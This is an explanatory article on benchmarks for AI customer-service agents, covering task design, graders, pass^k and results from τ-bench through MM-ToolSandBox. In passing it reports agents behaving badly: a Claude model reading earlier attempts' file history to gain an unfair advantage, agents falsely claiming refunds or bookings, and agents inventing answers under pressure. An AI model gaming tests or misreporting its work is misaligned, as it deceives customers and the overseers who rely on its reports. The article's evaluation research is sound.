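# Benchmarks of AI agents on customer-service tasks with domain rules and visual inputs

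## What a customer-service task for an AI agent consists of

Benchmarks of customer-service agents are standardised tests in which an AI system does the job of a support worker. The system receives a customer's request and the company's written rules, looks things up in the company's records, changes those records if needed, and stops when it has nothing left to do. The benchmark's software then checks whether the system finished the job correctly and within the rules. Early benchmarks, from 2024, used only typed conversation. Many later ones also include photographs, spreadsheets, PDFs or recordings.

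Such tests are necessary because agents can act. An agent connected to payment software can pay out money if it gets a refund rule wrong, whereas a chatbot would only give bad advice. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, gives two examples of damaging errors: reporting a refund that was never issued and applying a coupon to the wrong account.

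In this field, an agent is a language model that works over many steps by calling tools or operating software, rather than only replying. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes it the request, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results until the model stops. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts the model and harness together as the agent. A test score therefore measures both together, and the same model can score differently in another harness. Tasks with pictures usually require a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input.

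### The parts of a task

The following example is invented, and simpler than most real tasks. A customer writes to a shop, attaches a photograph of a cracked kettle and asks for a refund. The shop's order spreadsheet shows a price of $120 and delivery 12 days ago. The rules allow a refund within 14 days of delivery if the damage is visible, but staff must refer any such refund above $100 to a supervisor.

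The crack is clearly visible and the 14 days have not run out, so the customer has a good claim. But because of the price, the agent is not allowed to make the decision. The agent should open a ticket for the supervisor and pay nothing. If it issues the refund, it fails the task, even though the customer is pleased.

The customer's message is the request. The agent also has an assigned role, here a support worker at the shop, and a set of domain rules, which many papers call the policy. The photograph and the spreadsheet are the input assets, the files that come with the task. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks with images, audio, video and office files, packages the request, role, rules and input assets with an environment to work in and a verifier to grade the result.

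In two tasks from these benchmarks, the agent must combine the customer's request with an image or video and a set of rules. In the first, a customer sends a hand-drawn floor plan for a wedding, with a pencilled note cancelling one table. The agent, acting as a hotel's event coordinator, must count the remaining tables and chairs and price them at rates given only in the rules. In the second, a customer complains about a food courier and supplies a video and an order number. The agent must find the courier in an order table, and the rules forbid it to infer anything the video does not clearly show.

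Domain rules usually reach the agent as text in its standing instructions. The instructions in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of text conversations, tell the agent to "be helpful and always follow the policy", and most of the difficulty lies in cases where those two demands conflict. Software can enforce some of the rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for most of this work, has tools that return an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile. It leaves other rules, such as baggage allowances on flights, for the agent to apply unaided. This choice affects what a test can measure. If the kettle shop's refund tool rejected every amount above $100, no agent could break that rule, and a correct end result would be little evidence that the agent had understood it.

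The environment is the software and data that the agent can read or change. In the example, it consists of the order spreadsheet, a queue of tickets and a ledger of refunds. Every attempt should start from a fresh copy of the environment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by Anthropic, mentions internal tests in which the company's Claude model gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history left by earlier attempts. The end state is the records and files as the agent leaves them, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

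Many benchmarks also need a simulated user, because customers seldom give all the facts at once. This is a second language model that plays the customer from a hidden script. The script for the kettle might state that the customer wants a refund rather than a replacement, and has the order number but will not volunteer it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, script the opening request and release further facts only when the agent asks for them, so an agent that acts without asking is likely to act on too little information. TOBench's simulated customer is instructed to answer "I don't know" when the script doesn't cover a question, and to keep to its original wishes if the agent tries to change its mind. For now, though, TOBench delivers the whole request in a single message, which leaves little for the conversation to test.

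The simulated user in Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls, their results, or the database. Like a real customer, it can therefore leave satisfied by a false report. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which examined the use of simulated users on τ-bench, concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. The simulated user and the agent also word things differently from run to run, so a single pass may be partly luck. Researchers usually measure consistency with pass^k, the average probability that k separate attempts at a task all pass.

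### Two interfaces: structured tools and the screen

An agent can act on the kettle shop's records through structured tools. It does this by issuing a tool call, which is a command with a name and a few labelled values. For example, it might call "create ticket" with the order number, the reason and the supervisor's queue. The software checks the values, makes the change and returns a confirmation or an error. The agent doesn't need to see the ticket system's screen or find a button on it.

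Many benchmarks connect agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a program called a server publishes functions that a model may execute and data that it may read. Any application that follows the standard can use them. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation, when the project counted more than 10,000 active servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP lets benchmark builders assemble an environment largely from tools that other people have written. However, they lose some control, since a change to a server's descriptions or replies can alter how agents behave in the test, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

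An agent can instead operate the software made for human staff. A computer-use agent, in the narrow sense, receives a screenshot and responds with a mouse action or keystrokes. The harness carries these out and returns a new screenshot. To escalate the kettle claim, such an agent would have to find the order in a table, open the ticket form, choose the supervisor from a menu, type a reason and press the right button. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) contrasts this long series of actions with the single function call that may do the same job.

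Companies accept the longer route of clicking through a program's interface because it works with old or proprietary programs that offer no usable tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a tool call names an order explicitly, whereas the effect of a click depends on which window is active, how the page is laid out, whether it has finished loading and whether a notification has just appeared. For example, a click meant for "Escalate" can land on "Refund" if a banner pushes the buttons down.

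Agents that worked through the screen used to perform far worse than those with tools, but Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) report in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that the strongest agents now perform comparably through either. The interface still affects how to interpret a failure, because a screen-based agent that wrongly refunds the kettle may have misread the rule or just clicked the wrong button. Banerjee and colleagues use only structured tools so that they don't mistake problems with seeing and clicking for problems with the workflow.

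Visual input and screen control are separate, though the term "computer use" often covers both. An agent can receive the photograph of the kettle as a file and do all its work through tool calls. TOBench combines multimedia evidence with structured tools in this way. A test can also make an agent click through a sales system in which every fact it needs is plain text.

### Three ways to grade the result

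The verifier is the program, model, or combination of the two that determines whether a run passed. For the kettle task, suppose that a benchmark's builders try three verifiers separately. The first checks the end state and passes a run if exactly one ticket for this order is waiting for the supervisor and no refund has gone out. The second checks the log of the agent's steps and passes a run if the agent opened the photograph and the spreadsheet, created a ticket, and never called the refund tool. The third is a model judge, a language or vision-language model that grades a transcript or file. Here it is given only the conversation and asked whether the agent correctly told the customer that a supervisor would decide.

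| What the agent does | Right verdict | End state | Steps | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the $120 and tells the customer so | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Escalates because of the price, without opening the photograph | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Files the ticket but promises the customer the money | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Tells the customer that a supervisor will decide, but files no ticket | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
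| Files the same ticket twice | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Finds the price and date in the order confirmation instead of the spreadsheet, then escalates | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Comparing end states requires no subjective judgment and leaves the agent free to choose its route, but it cannot detect a right result reached for a bad reason. The agent that ignored the photograph would have sent the supervisor the same ticket for an undamaged kettle, which the rules do not allow it to treat as a valid claim. The final database does not show whether the agent asked before it acted. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark, where an agent may return an order without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires and the records will still match. The comparison also misses changes to records outside its scope, such as a refund to another customer when it covers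 only the kettle order.

End-state checks can also wrongly reject a result that the designers did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked the run as a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. An airline might object to staff looking for loopholes, and designers can settle whether such solutions are acceptable only by writing more precise rules.

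Checks on steps catch lucky guesses and forbidden actions, including those that leave no trace. In Banerjee and colleagues' scheme, a prohibited call counts against the agent even if the tool refuses it, and a correct final record cannot make up for the call. Which errors these checks miss depends on how narrowly they are written. In one of the benchmark's recorded runs, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The checks on the reply, the required actions and their order all passed. Only the state check caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

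The more common complaint is that step checks penalize good work. Anthropic found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. It advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. For customer service, that advice goes a little too far, because many business rules concern the path itself, such as verifying the caller's identity before discussing an account or obtaining consent before charging a card. A step check is well justified when a written rule requires the step, but poorly justified when it records only the designer's habit. The kettle rules make a refund depend on visible damage, so it is fair to require the agent to look at the photograph. The rules do not mention the spreadsheet, so the last run in the table fails the step check for no good reason.

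A model judge can assess things that are hard to check with a fixed test, such as whether an explanation is clear or a finished document looks right. In the kettle case, however, a judge that sees only the conversation has no way to tell a confident false report from a true one. Given a vaguer question, such as whether the customer was well served, it might well pass the agent that paid out the $120. Access to the log and the files would help with false reports, but the verdict would still depend on the wording of the criteria and on the model that applies them. Judges can also reach different verdicts on the same material from one run to the next, so Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts. A judge may also misread a photograph in the same way as the agent it is grading.

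Benchmark builders therefore tend to combine the methods. Banerjee and colleagues give their judge only the questions about wording, require it to cite the exact passage it relies on, and do not let it overrule the programmed checks. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the task score is their product, c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, so a single 0 fails the whole run. All five bad runs in the table would fail under this rule, but so would the good one, because a single unjustified rejection also makes the score 0.

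Anthropic argues for partial credit in tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails at once. Partial credit is sensible for a developer who wants to know what to fix. It is less useful to the kettle shop, since an agent can read the photograph correctly, find the order, write a courteous reply and still pay the $120 without the required approval.

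## 2024 to 2025: text conversations governed by a written policy

τ-bench gives no partial credit: a run passes or fails as a whole. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for businesses, released it on 17 June 2024. The name is short for "tool-agent-user". It contains no photographs or spreadsheets. The customer and the agent exchange typed messages, and the agent does all its work through structured tools.

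### How a τ-bench task runs

There are two domains, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50, each with its own database, tools and policy. *τ²-Bench*, which reuses both, lists 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders for the shop, and 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations for the airline. Some tools only read these records, for example to fetch a reservation's details. Others change them, for example by cancelling or making a reservation.

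In one airline task, the simulated user's hidden instruction is to play Mia Li, who wants to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline does not allow the change, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. She is also meant to be concise. The agent cannot see this instruction. Its own instructions contain the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the airline's policy. Under that policy, staff cannot modify a reservation in basic economy, the cheapest fare, or cancel it more than 24 hours after booking.

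Mia asks to change her flight. The agent finds out which reservation she means and looks it up. The record shows a basic economy fare booked at 6 p.m. the day before, so the agent must refuse the change. Mia can then bring up her second choice. Only 21 hours have passed since the booking, so the agent may cancel. It must then find a flight to San Francisco on the same day, get Mia's agreement, cancel the old reservation and book the new one. If she had written four hours later, the policy would have forbidden the cancellation too, and the agent should have left the database unchanged.

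When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct run would have left. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a refund total. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks.

This method works only if each task has one correct end state. If two flights to San Francisco suited Mia equally well, an agent could book either, and the program would reject one of them. The task writers therefore had to word the hidden instructions so that the customer's preferences, together with the policy, left a single solution. The simulated user must also follow its instructions, because a customer who accepts the wrong flight can make a good agent fail.

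### Which rule breaches the comparison catches

τ-bench's task writers worked out in advance what a compliant agent would change, and the grading program checks only for that result, not whether the agent followed each policy rule. Suppose the agent breaks the rule on basic economy and changes the flights on Mia's existing reservation. She still gets to San Francisco, but the run fails because the database now holds one altered reservation instead of a cancelled one and a new one. How polite or persuasive the agent was doesn't affect the grade.

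The comparison works less well for rules about conduct, such as the rule in the previous section that the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before acting. Reading a record doesn't change the database, so an agent could look up a stranger's reservation, or read its details out to Mia, and still pass. Most false statements also go undetected, because the information check only tests whether the agent gave the required facts. An agent that wrongly told Mia she could cancel any basic economy fare at any time would pass if its bookings were right.

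An agent can also reach the correct database by luck. One that never checked the booking time would cancel Mia's reservation just as a careful agent would. A second task with a booking 25 hours old would reveal the mistake, so varied tasks partly make up for the weak check on each run. But if the program compares only databases, it can't detect that an agent never asks for confirmation, no matter how many tasks it includes. And when the agent should refuse everything, the expected database is the starting one, so an agent that gives up without understanding the request can match it.

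τ-bench is thus a fairly good test of whether an agent makes forbidden changes, and a poor one of whether it follows procedure.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that k separate attempts at a task all pass, averaged over all tasks.

Nobody can observe that probability directly, so testers run each task n times, count the c runs that pass, and calculate

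pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only passes. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n runs are all passes. If an agent passed a task in 6 of 8 runs and k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four runs and C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four passes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 21%.

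Raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power, which gives (6/8)⁴ or about 32%, overestimates the chance of four passes in a row on average. The same bias appears in a smaller example, where an agent passes a task half the time and so has a 25% chance of passing twice in a row. Testers who run the task twice will see two passes a quarter of the time, one pass half the time, and none a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed pass rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% in those cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula with combinations gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for the correct average of 25%.

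An older measure, pass@k, is easy to confuse with pass^k but rewards the opposite quality. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, and its estimator is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The two diverge quickly for the agent with 6 passes in 8 runs:

| k | pass^k: all k attempts pass | pass@k: at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |
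| 8 | 0% | 100% |

pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that runs. A support agent rarely has that option. If its first attempt pays a refund to the wrong card, a correct second attempt does not bring the money back.

The first results were poor. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single attempt. Sierra reported that the model passed all eight repeats of the same shop task only about 25% of the time. If every shop task had carried the same 61% chance of success, the chance of eight passes in a row would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The much higher reported figure means that GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably and that its failures were concentrated in the rest.

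AI companies soon adopted the test. According to Sierra, Anthropic used it to advertise successive Claude models and began to discuss pass^k in the documents released with them. Within about a year of the test's release, the best models were completing more than 80% of tasks in the shop domain on a single attempt. But some high scores were unsound. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, withdrew all results for one type of agent because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

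### τ²-bench: customers who do part of the work

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, and the customer just supplies information. But in technical support, the fault is often in a device the company cannot access. Sierra's successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025 and added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools.

The agent works for a mobile phone company and has 13 tools for the company's records of customers, lines and plans. The simulated user has 30 tools for a simulated phone. Fifteen read the phone's condition, such as by checking the status bar, and 15 change it, such as by switching airplane mode on or off. A customer might report that mobile data has stopped working. The agent can see that roaming is off for the line and enable it, but it cannot see or touch the phone, so it has to ask the customer what the screen shows, interpret the answer,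 and explain what to press.

The paper formalises this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players, the agent and the customer, take turns acting on a shared world and each sees only part of it. The state of that world consists of the agent's database, the customer's database, and the history of everything both have said and done. On each turn, a player either sends a message or calls one of its own tools. A change on one side can affect the other. For example, when the agent enables roaming, the customer's phone can then connect abroad.

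τ²-bench also replaced handwritten telecom tasks with a generator. Its building blocks are single faults, and each fault comes with three kinds of function. One creates the problem, for example by turning airplane mode on. Another repairs it, using only tools that the agent or customer has. The third tests the result, for example by asserting that the phone has service. The generator selects faults from 15 groups, never more than one from each, and combines them into a task. Software then confirms that the task is unsolved until every repair is in place and solved once they all are. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114 with between two and nine faults each.

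The paper describes no grading for telecom other than tests on the finished state. These check whether the phone works again, but not what steps the agent took. The telecom policy is also largely a troubleshooting guide, whereas the shop and airline policies contain many limits on what a customer may have. A high telecom score is therefore weaker evidence of rule-following than the same score in the airline domain, although some telecom tasks require the agent to hand the customer to a human.

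#### Why telecom was hard in 2025

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, passed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks in a single attempt, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest telecom score, 49%. It scored about the same on the airline tasks, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k rose, which means it was less consistent there across repeated attempts.

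To find the cause, the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent a written ticket describing the problem, along with every tool, including those for the phone. When the agents went back to a normal conversation, GPT-4.1's score fell by 18 percentage points and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by 25. Guiding another person was clearly a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-4.1 still failed about half the tasks when working alone. In the normal setting, agents failed nearly all tasks that needed more than seven actions, and having all the tools helped less as tasks grew longer.

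In another variant, the agent had the correct sequence of tool calls from the start and only needed to guide the customer through it. Scores rose more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. The researchers also rewrote the policy as a more detailed workflow. This helped slightly in ordinary conversations but lowered scores when the agent already had the correct sequence. The researchers suspect that the second set of directions confused the agent.

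The simulated customer's character also affected how well agents did. In some tasks the customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and in others an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian who was confused by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. Less predictably, customers with no described character were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder. The paper acknowledges that it does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice, which is a limitation in a test of technical support.

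#### Errors by the simulated user

Giving the simulated user tools also left it less room to invent things. In telecom, the simulated phone limits what the user can do and determines what it sees, while in the older domains only a long written instruction guides its behavior. Human annotators reviewed conversations from all three domains and counted the simulated user's mistakes, separating out the critical ones that made the task impossible to complete.

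| Domain | Conversations reviewed | With any error by the simulated user | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, even a flawless agent would fail about 13% of its airline runs with that simulated user. The effect is greater on pass^k. If the critical errors occurred at random, a flawless agent would pass four airline runs in a row only 0.87⁴ of the time, or about 57%. The errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would reduce the effect. Either way, the simulated customer, rather than the agent, causes part of the inconsistency that pass^k measures in the older domains.

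### Where the scores stand in 2026

Telecom, where the best agent in the paper failed half the tasks, no longer separates strong models. In April 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that its new model scored 98.0% without prompt tuning, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. By November, seventeen months after the paper appeared, the three highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, were 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. A score of 99.1% means one failure in 114 tasks. Two of the three leaders, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, are compact models rather than the most capable ones available.

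The shop and airline domains have proved more stubborn. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark in a test collection from the UK AI Security Institute, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 beside those from the official leaderboard:

| Domain | Inspect Evals, one run per task | Official leaderboard, four runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 95.8% |

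The two versions agree well, given how few tasks there are. The 58.0% airline score has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 72%. A five-point lead on 50 airline tasks, run once each, is therefore not good evidence that one model is better than another. Repeated runs reduce the error from chance variation within each task, but 50 tasks still cannot represent everything an airline's customers might ask.

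On 29 October 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* page had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place with 79.9%, the highest recent airline score and well above GPT-5's. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, uses the test to check whether different companies hosting the same model deliver the same quality, not to compare the abilities of models. It is unclear how much agents could still improve on that score. Critical errors by the simulated user might account for a good part of the gap to 100%, and *τ-bench (airline, original)*, another of the Princeton pages, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks.

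Older and newer scores are also difficult to compare because they may refer to different versions of the tasks. τ³-bench, released in March 2026 as the successor to *τ²-Bench*, corrected wrong answers and ambiguous wording in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. It also added spoken conversations and a banking domain with rules spread over hundreds of documents. For comparison with the spoken tests, Sierra reported text scores of about 85% for models that reason at length before replying and about 54% for models that do not.

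The older tasks can thus still distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but they are a poor way to compare the best models of late 2026. Those models' telecom scores have no room left to rise, and a difference of a few points in the airline domain could come from the simulated customer, a faulty answer key or the small number of tasks. Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* helps with part of this problem by marking a result as verified only if the submission includes the full record of every conversation, which lets readers check whether a failed run was the agent's fault.

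## 2025 to 2026: customers who send pictures

In τ-bench, the agent receives every fact it needs as text. When a tool returns the fare and booking time of Mia's reservation, the agent can read both directly, though it may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Customers of online shops often send photographs of damaged goods or screenshots of prices, and the agent then also has to work out the facts from the images.

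### From image to record to rule

Suppose a customer buys a washing machine, sees it on sale a week later and asks the shop to refund the difference. The only evidence of the new price is a screenshot. The agent must notice that the screenshot matters, open it and read the price correctly. It must also check that the machine in the screenshot is the one in the customer's order and look up what the customer paid. Then it must apply the shop's rule, which might cover only purchases from the past 30 days.

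An early mistake can undermine the later steps. An agent that mistakes the machine for a different model may look up the wrong order and apply the rule correctly to that order. *AgentVista* (2026), a test of agents that combine images with web searches and code, reports that many failures start with a misidentified object and continue with wrong searches and unreliable tool use. Small error rates also compound. If an agent got each of the four steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 81% of the time.

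The end state of a task seldom shows which step went wrong. A wrong refund amount could come from a misread price, the wrong order or a misunderstood rule, and each needs a different fix. The best way to separate these causes would be to run every task twice, once with the picture and once with a correct written description of it. Failures that occur only with the picture would come from the picture, and the rest from the records, the rules or the conversation. None of the studies below made this comparison, so their evidence about what causes failures is indirect.

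### ECom-Bench: support cases from a home-goods shop

*ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025 from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaoduo AI, a Chinese company that builds customer-service software. It has 53 tasks, 18 of them with images, and the agent acts through structured tools.

The tasks are based on real online conversations about furniture and home appliances. Trained support staff read the conversations, picked out what each customer wanted and turned it into instructions for a simulated user. Because the commercial data were sensitive, the researchers had a language model generate the database of products, orders, deliveries and invoices from the company's internal data, and human experts then corrected the records.

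A language model also read past conversations and wrote hundreds of customer personas. Each describes a type of shopper, a way of talking and a temperament, which covers mood, patience, attention to detail, trust in the staff and awareness of consumer rights.

The simulated user sends a picture by pasting a link from its instructions into a message. In the standard set-up, the agent is a text-only model, so it must call an image-reading tool, which passes the picture to a separate vision-language model. Image reading is one of 21 categories of tools, all of which follow MCP. Other tools look up products, change orders and handle returns, and some work only if the agent calls them in a fixed order. The agent gets its rules from operating documents written for online shops.

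The scoring program compares databases and looks for required keywords, much as in τ-bench. It also checks that the agent called the necessary lookup tools, which catches an agent that guesses a fact instead of retrieving it. The keywords are the main evidence that the agent understood a picture. But a price from a screenshot can be missing from the reply because the agent never opened the picture, received a wrong reading or just didn't mention the price, and the check doesn't distinguish these cases.

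#### A price-protection request

The paper includes one complete image case. It concerns price protection, a shop's promise to refund the difference if a price drops after purchase. The simulated customer is calm, patient and careful about details, and wants to claim price protection with a screenshot as proof, receive the money on a gift card for the retailer JD.com, book installation for Thursday, and get a personal invoice.

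In the successful run, the agent replies to the screenshot with a current price of 1,707.65 yuan and an original price of 2,009 yuan, and asks whether the customer wants to apply for price protection. The customer agrees and names the gift card, and the agent correctly reports a refund of 301.35 yuan, the difference between the two prices. It then books installation for Thursday morning. The customer asks for the invoice in their own name, with the phone number from the order, and the agent issues it to Lin Yunpei.

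In the failed run, the agent gives the same correct refund amount, 301.35 yuan, but announces it immediately, before the customer has said where the money should go. It first runs into trouble with the installation, because it cannot find any installation service for the product. The customer offers a product link and then the order number 1234567890, but the agent finds no match for either. The invoice fails for the same reason.

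The printed failure therefore came from the agent not connecting the later requests to the customer's order, rather than from the picture. The simulated user probably contributed. Its published profile contains no order number, and 1234567890 looks made up. The name it gives for the invoice, Zhang San, also looks made up, since it is a Chinese equivalent of John Doe.

Even for the successful run, the transcript does not show whether the 2,009 yuan came from the order or from a crossed-out price in the screenshot. The source matters because price protection should depend on what the customer paid. The transcript also omits the shop's conditions for price protection, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent checked them.

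#### Results

Wang and colleagues ran each task three times with seven models. Two of the models could process the pictures directly, and the other five used the image-reading tool.

| Model running the conversation | How it reads pictures | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Through the tool | 44.0% | 17.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k | Through the tool | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Through the tool | 36.5% | 15.1% |
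| Doubao-Pro-Vision | Directly | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen-Max | Through the tool | 15.1% | 5.7% |
| Moonshot-V1-32k | Through the tool | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Directly | 8.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o attempted each task eight times and passed all eight attempts on four of the 53 tasks (7.55%). The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

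The customer's manner also affected the agent's score. On 20 tasks chosen because they were sensitive to it, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 58.3% with calm, patient and clear customers, and 40.0% with angry, impatient and vague ones. Vagueness alone lowered the score to 45.0%, and anger alone to 55.0%. The researchers noticed that anger could lead the agent to make up an answer instead of looking it up.

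ECom-Bench does not separate misreading an image from misapplying a rule. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures in 159 runs by Doubao-1.5-Pro into wrong arguments to a tool, wrong decisions and partly solved problems. Wrong decisions were the most common and included both querying the wrong order and choosing the wrong tool, so an agent that misread an order number in a photograph would be counted with one that misunderstood the shop's procedure. The paper also gives no separate score for the 18 image tasks, so it does not show how much harder pictures made the work. Wang and colleagues released the code and data when the paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, so other researchers could now measure this.

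### MindFlow: asking a vision model targeted questions

*MindFlow* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also from July 2025 and largely by the same researchers, describes an agent rather than a benchmark. It starts from the premise that a vision-language model often writes wordy, unfocused or invented replies when it has to handle the whole job. MindFlow therefore has a text model run the conversation and use the vision-language model as a tool. To get information from a picture, the text model sends the vision-language model a narrow instruction, such as "Describe the damage shown in the image". It then uses the description, the order and the shop's policies to decide what to do.

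For the cracked kettle in the first section, the vision model would describe the crack and the text model would apply the $100 limit. The description leaves a written record, so a reader can check whether an agent that wrongly paid the refund misread the picture or misapplied the rule. But the text model receives only the details it requests, and a query about damage may not reveal that the photograph shows a different kettle from the one in the order.

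MindFlow also replaces long web links with short placeholders such as "Image 1", which are easier for the model to handle. It drafts several plans, scores each on how well it would meet the customer's request, and carries out the one with the highest score.

#### What the tests showed

Gong and colleagues tried MindFlow in a real online shop for household goods. They assigned customers at random to MindFlow or to the existing rule-based system and compared the two on an "AI contribution ratio":

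AI contribution ratio = AI messages that human staff judged appropriate ÷ (all AI messages + all messages from human staff)

For product questions, the ratio rose from 31.39% with the old system to 89.82% with MindFlow. For questions about orders and deliveries, it rose only slightly, from 64.56% to 65.15%. The paper's headline improvement of 93.53% is the average of the two relative gains, 186% and about 1%, so nearly all of it comes from product questions. The old system relied on answers that staff had configured by hand and seldom updated, whereas MindFlow looked up current product information.

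This is good evidence that MindFlow could answer product questions better than the old system. The paper does not report separate results for conversations with pictures, so the evidence about those is weak. The ratio also counts suitable messages rather than solved problems.

The evidence for the vision-as-a-tool design comes from ECom-Bench. Within the Doubao family, a text model using a vision tool scored 108% higher on pass@1 than a vision-language model running the conversation itself, and within the Qwen family it scored 200% higher. However, 35 of the 53 tasks have no pictures, so the vision-language models may have been worse at using tools and following instructions. A fairer test would use the same vision-language model in both set-ups.

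The placeholders nearly halved the average time for image tasks, from 11.59 to 5.93 seconds. They also raised pass^5 by 37.5% in relative terms, and the planning step raised it by 62.5%, but neither improved pass@1. The absolute gains were probably small. If the researchers ran each task five times, those percentages would fit an increase from eight tasks passed in all five runs to 11 with the placeholders and 13 with the planning step.

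MindFlow's written descriptions could be used to separate misreading from misapplying a rule, but Gong and colleagues did not publish that breakdown. They report, without giving numbers, that the vision-language models failed more often at matching pictures to text when they ran the conversation.

### MM-ToolSandBox: pictures the agent must return to

A customer may send several pictures over a long conversation, and the agent may need an early one again much later. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which Apple released in July 2026, tests agents on this problem outside customer service. The simulated user is a busy supervisor who delegates everyday jobs to an assistant with tools for simulated shopping, email, notes and expense-sharing apps. Like a customer-service agent, the assistant must extract facts from pictures and use them to change records.

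The software stores each picture in a database under a fixed identifier, which tools and later messages can use to refer to it. The agent can crop, enlarge or rotate a picture, but receives no instruction to do so. The simulated user cannot see the pictures, and its instructions forbid it to reveal what they contain, so it cannot help an agent that struggles to read one. In some scenarios the user describes a picture wrongly, and the agent should notice the discrepancy.

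The benchmark has 258 scenarios, 1,284 images and 511 tools. Each scenario lasts two to five rounds and uses three to six images from public collections of documents, charts, street scenes and screenshots. A language model wrote the scenarios. The researchers then gave an agent the expected answers and had it attempt each scenario to check that a solution existed. Human experts reviewed 300 scenarios, corrected about 50 and removed 42.

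#### Two scores for the same run

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produces the main score from the conversation, the tool calls, the changes to the records and the pictures. It checks whether the agent completed the main task, followed every detail of the request, used its tools validly, avoided unwanted actions and got its facts right. A run passes only if it meets all five criteria.

Ma and colleagues tested the judge on 100 runs that three experts had also graded. It wrongly passed two of the 56 runs that most of the experts failed, and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. The published success rates are therefore probably somewhat too low.

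The other score, Entity F1, gives partial credit for the end state. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's changes to the records that match the expected ones, and recall (R) is the share of the expected changes that the agent made. The score combines them:

Entity F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A refund record with the right customer, order and date but the wrong amount would still earn most of the credit. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, about half of the runs with an Entity F1 of at least 0.8 failed the judge's stricter test.

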